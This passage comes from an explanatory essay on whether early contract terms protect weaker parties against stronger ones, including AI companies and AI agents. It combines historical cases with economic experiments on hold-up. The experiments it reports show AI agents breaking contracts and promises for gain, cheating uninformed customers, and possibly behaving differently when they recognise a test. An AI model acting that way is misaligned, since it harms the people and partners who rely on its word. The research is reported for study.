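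| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The reported $100 billion covered only the earliest investors. Later investors and employees had claims too, so the total would have had to be much larger before the cap became the better deal for the nonprofit. The exchange helped the nonprofit if OpenAI did moderately well. If OpenAI became extraordinarily rich, which was the case the cap was for, the extra shares would offset part of the nonprofit's loss, but the exchange would probably still leave it worse off.

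The law preserved a different term, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business. OpenAI had planned to end that control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. The attorneys general could block a restructuring, so their leverage did not depend on OpenAI needing their money or work.

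It is harder to say whether the loss of the cap was mutual. The nonprofit agreed to it, and may have judged that 26% of a well-funded company was worth more than a claim on profits that a poorer company might never earn. But the cap was supposed to benefit humanity as a whole, and most people had no part in the talks. Two parties can willingly give up a term that protected someone else. The same could happen to promises to the public that AI companies make in their contracts with investors or with each other.

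### What kept some terms in force

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong or changed dramatically, so they can't show how often early terms last. They are still useful for comparing what held each term in place.

| Term | What happened to it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chad's spending rules | Chad rewrote them within about two years of the first oil | The Bank's penalties became small beside the oil revenue |
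| The oil companies' contract with Chad | Largely unchanged by 2009 | Chad's conflict with the Bank shielded the companies |
| The dockworkers' income guarantee | Lapsed in 1966, returned in 1972 and still exists | The union could still close the ports |
| The dockworkers' protection from layoffs | Held, although hours fell | Retirement and limits on hiring did most of the work |
| The AGI clause | Removed in 2026 before anyone used it | Both companies preferred certainty |
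| The cap on investors' returns | Replaced by shares in 2025 | OpenAI needed investors who would not accept it |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | Survived the restructuring | State officials could block its removal |

Terms have lasted best when the people who won them kept their leverage, but the dockworkers kept theirs largely because of geography. Ships have to stop at a port, and the union represented nearly everyone who worked there. People who write text or label images for AI companies have nothing similar unless they organise. Even the dockworkers would lose their leverage if robots could do all the work at the quay, including the repairs.

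An outside enforcer can replace leverage for a while. The Bank got Chad to negotiate again in 2006, when it could still freeze the account, but failed in 2008 after giving up that power. The attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI needed their consent then. A regulator that wants to hold an AI company to early terms should therefore be wary of trading its means of enforcement for a broader promise, however generous it looks.

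Several of the terms also failed because they stayed fixed while the amounts at stake changed. The Bank's penalty did not grow with the price of oil, and the employers' $5 million a year did not grow with the savings from containers. A percentage stake adjusts automatically. If OpenAI's value rises tenfold, so does the value of a 26% stake, unless the company dilutes it by issuing new shares. While the public still has permits and electricity to offer, it could ask AI companies for shares instead of fixed payments. But shares, like other contract terms, would protect people only if courts could enforce them against the other party.

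## Do contracts protect the party that invests first? Experiments with people and AI agents

An agreement that no court can enforce protects the weaker party only if the stronger one chooses to keep it. Historical cases provide little evidence of how much the agreement itself affects that choice, because prices, laws and alliances usually change at the same time. In a laboratory, researchers can vary the contract and keep everything else the same.

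### A game with four contracts

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 960 participants, who played for money as sellers and buyers. A seller could pay €8 to adapt a product to one buyer. This raised the product's value to that buyer from €10 to €22, so the pair gained €4 overall. The product was worth nothing to anyone else. Each pair played once, under one of four arrangements.

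With no contract, the buyer names a price after seeing whether the seller has adapted the product, and the seller can only accept or refuse. A selfish buyer then offers almost nothing. The seller would lose about 8 by adapting the product, so the seller doesn't adapt it.

With a fixed price of 15, the seller keeps 15 if it does nothing and 7 if it adapts the product, so it does nothing. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it should refuse to sign.

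With a binding option, the buyer can either buy at 15 or not buy. The buyer will pay 15 only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller earns 15 − 8 = 7 by adapting it and nothing otherwise. The buyer then gains 22 − 15 = 7.

If the option contract can be renegotiated, the buyer can let its right to buy at 15 lapse and name a new price of 1. The seller should therefore be no more willing to invest than with no contract.

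| Contract | Prediction | Pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | No investment | 41.5% (22 of 53) |
| Fixed price | No investment, and the buyer refuses to sign | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| Binding option | Investment | 90.9% (50 of 55) |
| Renegotiable option | No investment | 67.2% (43 of 64) |

The binding option worked about as well as the theory predicts. Under the fixed price, 46 of the 64 pairs signed, but only 15 of those sellers then adapted the product. The buyers gained €7 in those 15 cases and lost €5 in the other 31. On average they lost about €1, so many of them had probably trusted the seller too much.

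The result for the renegotiable option is the hardest to explain. Sellers invested about 26 percentage points more often under it than with no contract, though with so few pairs the size of the effect is uncertain (the rough 95% range is 8 to 43 points). Some sellers may have invested with no contract because they expected the buyer to be fair and share the gain. But the buyer is just as free to name a low price under the renegotiable option, so sellers who rely on the buyer's fairness should invest equally often in both cases.

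Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract may have acted as a reference point, in line with Hart and Moore's theory. A seller whose contract names a price of 15 may feel cheated by an offer of 1 and refuse it. Refusing costs the seller 1 and the buyer 21, so a buyer who fears a refusal has good reason to offer more. On this account, a contract that the buyer can legally ignore still gives the seller some leverage, because it makes the seller more willing to refuse a low offer.

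### The same game between AI agents

In October 2026 Junwei Yao and eight co-authors published *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, which reports the same game played between AI agents. The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each instructed to maximise its company's profit. They played 96 business scenarios, with the original amounts in thousands of dollars or triple those amounts. The researchers added a version with no contract, in which the rules mentioned 15 as a common but non-binding price.

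Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with the non-binding price, the renegotiable option or no contract. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract. The renegotiable option made no difference, although it had raised investment considerably among people.

These sellers never invested without a binding option, so the games could not show how buyers would have treated a seller that did. Yao and colleagues therefore asked new buyer agents, which offered at most $1,000 for an adapted product worth $22,000 to them. Opus buyers that had already played the first part of a game were sometimes more generous, offering at least the seller's cost in 11 of 64 cases with no contract and 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. If the contract had any effect on these buyers, it was the opposite of the effect Hoppe and Schmitz inferred for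 people.

The researchers also asked 768 seller agents whether they would accept a very low offer for a product they had already adapted. All of them accepted. One Opus seller explained that the deal was a single interaction, "so rejecting buys no future leverage".

There was one faint sign of a reference point. In a version that did not ask for written reasons, Opus sellers refused offers of zero in 21 of 65 cases under the renegotiable option, compared with 2 of 96 with no contract. A seller loses nothing by refusing zero, so this reaction is much weaker than the resentment that might protect a human seller.

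### Instructions, recall and calculation

The results were the same without the instruction to maximise profit, which could have produced them by itself. Describing the deal in ordinary business language without payoff formulas made no difference either, nor did leaving out the sentence saying that the deal was a single interaction. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved almost identically. Across all these versions, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to invest without a binding option, and two invested. However, each agent was still acting as a company's sales or purchasing agent, and it may have inferred from that role alone whose interests to serve.

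The models seem to have worked out whether to invest from the numbers in front of them, rather than repeating a lesson from economics texts that a binding option protects an investment. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the option price so that investing would be a mistake. If the price in the original game were 9, for example, the buyer would buy even the unadapted product, which is worth 10 to it, and the seller would gain nothing by spending 8 to adapt it. In one case they tested, adapting the product cost 30 and secured a sale at only 21. Of the 185 sellers that faced a decision like this, 184 did not invest.

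The results reversed when the seller could name the final price. With no contract, every seller adapted the product and asked for about 22, which left it with roughly 14 after costs, compared with 10 for an unadapted product. With the renegotiable option, no seller invested, because the buyer could insist on paying 15 for an adapted product, which would have left the seller with only 7 after costs.

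So the same clause can be useless or harmful to an investor, depending on who makes the last offer. An AI company that already has what it needs would presumably make the last offer. People who train its AI system might therefore gain more from keeping the right to set the price of their next contribution than from a promised price that the company can reopen.

### An AI buyer and a human seller

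These agents traded once, with another AI, and had no reputation to protect. The human figures come from a separate study with its own participants and incentives, so the size of the gap between people and AI agents is uncertain. More importantly, an AI that offers another AI almost nothing might offer a person more if it expects the person to refuse a low offer.

Suppose a selfish AI buyer thinks a human seller will certainly accept 9, which just covers the cost of adapting the product, but will refuse an offer of 1 with probability r. Offering 9 leaves the AI with 22 − 9 = 13. Offering 1 leaves it with 21(1 − r) on average. It will offer 9 if

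13 > 21(1 − r)

which means that r must be above 8/21, or about 38%. If a contract makes people angry enough about low offers, it can protect them even from an AI that feels no obligation to keep it.

This protection depends on how much the AI needs the product. If its independence (θ) were 0.9, it could get 19.8 of the 22 without the seller, so it would rather do without than pay 9.

Researchers have only begun to study how people bargain when they believe the other side is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, over ten rounds with the same partners. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all were human.

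In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than those with the human label. When a player with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, the first proposal gave the opponent labeled human 3.3 points on average and the one labeled AI 2.4. Most of the gap in earnings came from worse terms rather than exclusion, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human.

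People who send an AI agent to bargain for them could therefore get worse terms from other people than if they bargained themselves. The result may also mean that people feel less obliged to treat an AI fairly, which would make their promises to AI systems harder to believe. A person played every "AI", so the experiment did not test how an AI would treat people.

Some studies have people play against real AI models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses 1,788 human decisions from games in which a person and a language model took turns making offers, and the choices of 195 people who played ten rounds against strategies taken from GPT-4. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) put an AI agent into bargaining games with a changing population of people and other agents to study how they react to repeated pressure. None of these games requires one side to sink a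 cost before the price is settled, so they don't test hold-up.

### Repeated dealings between AI agents

The one-shot game leaves out repetition, which gives a buyer that wants another product next year a reason to pay for this one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six AI models, most of them from 2025. It used four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. One is close to hold-up. If the first player invests, the second can share the proceeds, leaving each with 10, or keep all 20. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

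On the scale below, 0% is what the agents would get if nobody cooperated and 100% is what they would get if everyone did.

| Arrangement | Average result across the four games |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| The same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80% |

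In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, but reputation was the least effective. Dealing with the same partner again worked much better, but the agents didn't know when the game would end, because each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

A known end date makes a large difference. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), AI agents carried out supply contracts over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, with nobody to enforce the terms. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games against a supplier programmed to keep its side, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. By doing so, it earned only about 6% more than a customer that kept its word. Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, broke the contract in 42% of games.

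This is the weakness of paying in instalments when both sides know which instalment is last. The agents' behaviour was also easy to change. Across models and roles, they broke between 16% and 90% of contracts with cooperative partners, but only between 2.8% and 13.1% when they were told not to break contracts first or that the two sides would deal with each other again. That is encouraging, but the instructions came from the agent's own side. A worker or a town can't write the prompt for an AI company's negotiator, and the company would earn less by telling it to honour its contracts.

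Repeated dealings may not protect the weaker party if it can't tell what it received. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers, like mechanics, knew better than their AI customers which service the customers needed. Over repeated rounds, prices fell and customers entered the market, but the sellers kept cheating them because the customers mostly looked at the price. People who buy advice or safety testing from an AI company could have the same problem.

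### Enforced contracts and the weaker side

A board game most closely resembles the situation of people dealing with an increasingly independent AI. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents coloured chips to pay for crossing coloured squares. On some boards, one agent could reach the goal alone, while the other needed its partner's chips. The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises.

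Across six models and all board types, the agents failed on average to provide 32% of the help they had promised. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models in one-shot games and also reports that they readily break public promises for their own gain.

When a program enforced the agreed payments, the weaker agent's average reward rose by 68% on the unequal boards. The stronger agent did no worse than without a contract, but not significantly better. This supports the view that enforceable terms are worth having even for a party with little leverage, if the stronger party agrees to them.

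The stronger agents may have agreed to generous terms because they were poor negotiators. In about half of the contracts on unequal boards, each side promised to pay for the same number of squares, though only one needed help. When contracts could instead transfer points, the results were often much more lopsided. A take-it-or-leave-it demand gained the stronger agent 7.4 points on average, out of a possible 20. The models in this experiment were also older than those in the hold-up game, and newer models might notice their advantage more often.

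Differences between negotiating agents can matter as much as the contract. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over supply contracts. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the most capable group never did. But how the two sides divided the gains depended mainly on how patient the prompt told each agent to be, which explained 90% of the variation that the researchers could attribute to their design.

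Patience is one of the advantages behind Mohseni's bargaining weights. A person who needs money this month can't simply choose to be patient, but a company can make its agent as patient as it likes, however much delay hurts the company. People could give their own agents the same instruction, but they would still have to go without the money while they wait.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

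To test whether an agreement restrains an AI that could ignore it, researchers would need to combine features that have so far appeared in separate studies. People would play the seller in Hoppe and Schmitz's game for real money, knowing whether the buyer was an AI or another person. The same experiment would include both kinds of buyer, so the comparison would no longer depend on two different laboratories.

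The basic version of the experiment would be cheap to run. If an AI buyer affected sellers as much as human buyers did in the 2011 study, about 55 sellers with no contract and 55 with the renegotiable option would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups. Detecting an effect half that size would take more than 200 sellers in each group.

A longer version would test whether it matters when an agreement is signed. Each pair would play many rounds without knowing which was the last, and the AI would gradually learn to produce the adapted product alone, so that θ rose from 0 to 0.9. The people would be split into five groups. The first would sign a renegotiable contract at the start, the second would sign one when θ reached 0.5, and the third would never sign. The fourth would have a contract that the computer enforced. The fifth would have no contract but could withhold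 part of what the AI needed in each round.

If the people who signed early still earned more than the others at θ = 0.9, the agreement itself would be restraining the AI. If they earned no more than those who never signed, while people with enforced contracts did well, early terms would be worth having only with enforcement. If the fifth group earned more, that would support keeping control. If all groups did equally well, the timing of the agreement would matter much less than supporters of early agreements think.

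The researchers would also want to know whether an AI that broke an agreement had meant to keep it when it signed. To find this out, *When Agents Lie* (2026) has agents record what they intend to do in a private planning stage before they act. The AI would also need to believe that the money and the other player were real, since a model that recognises a test might keep a promise it would otherwise break.
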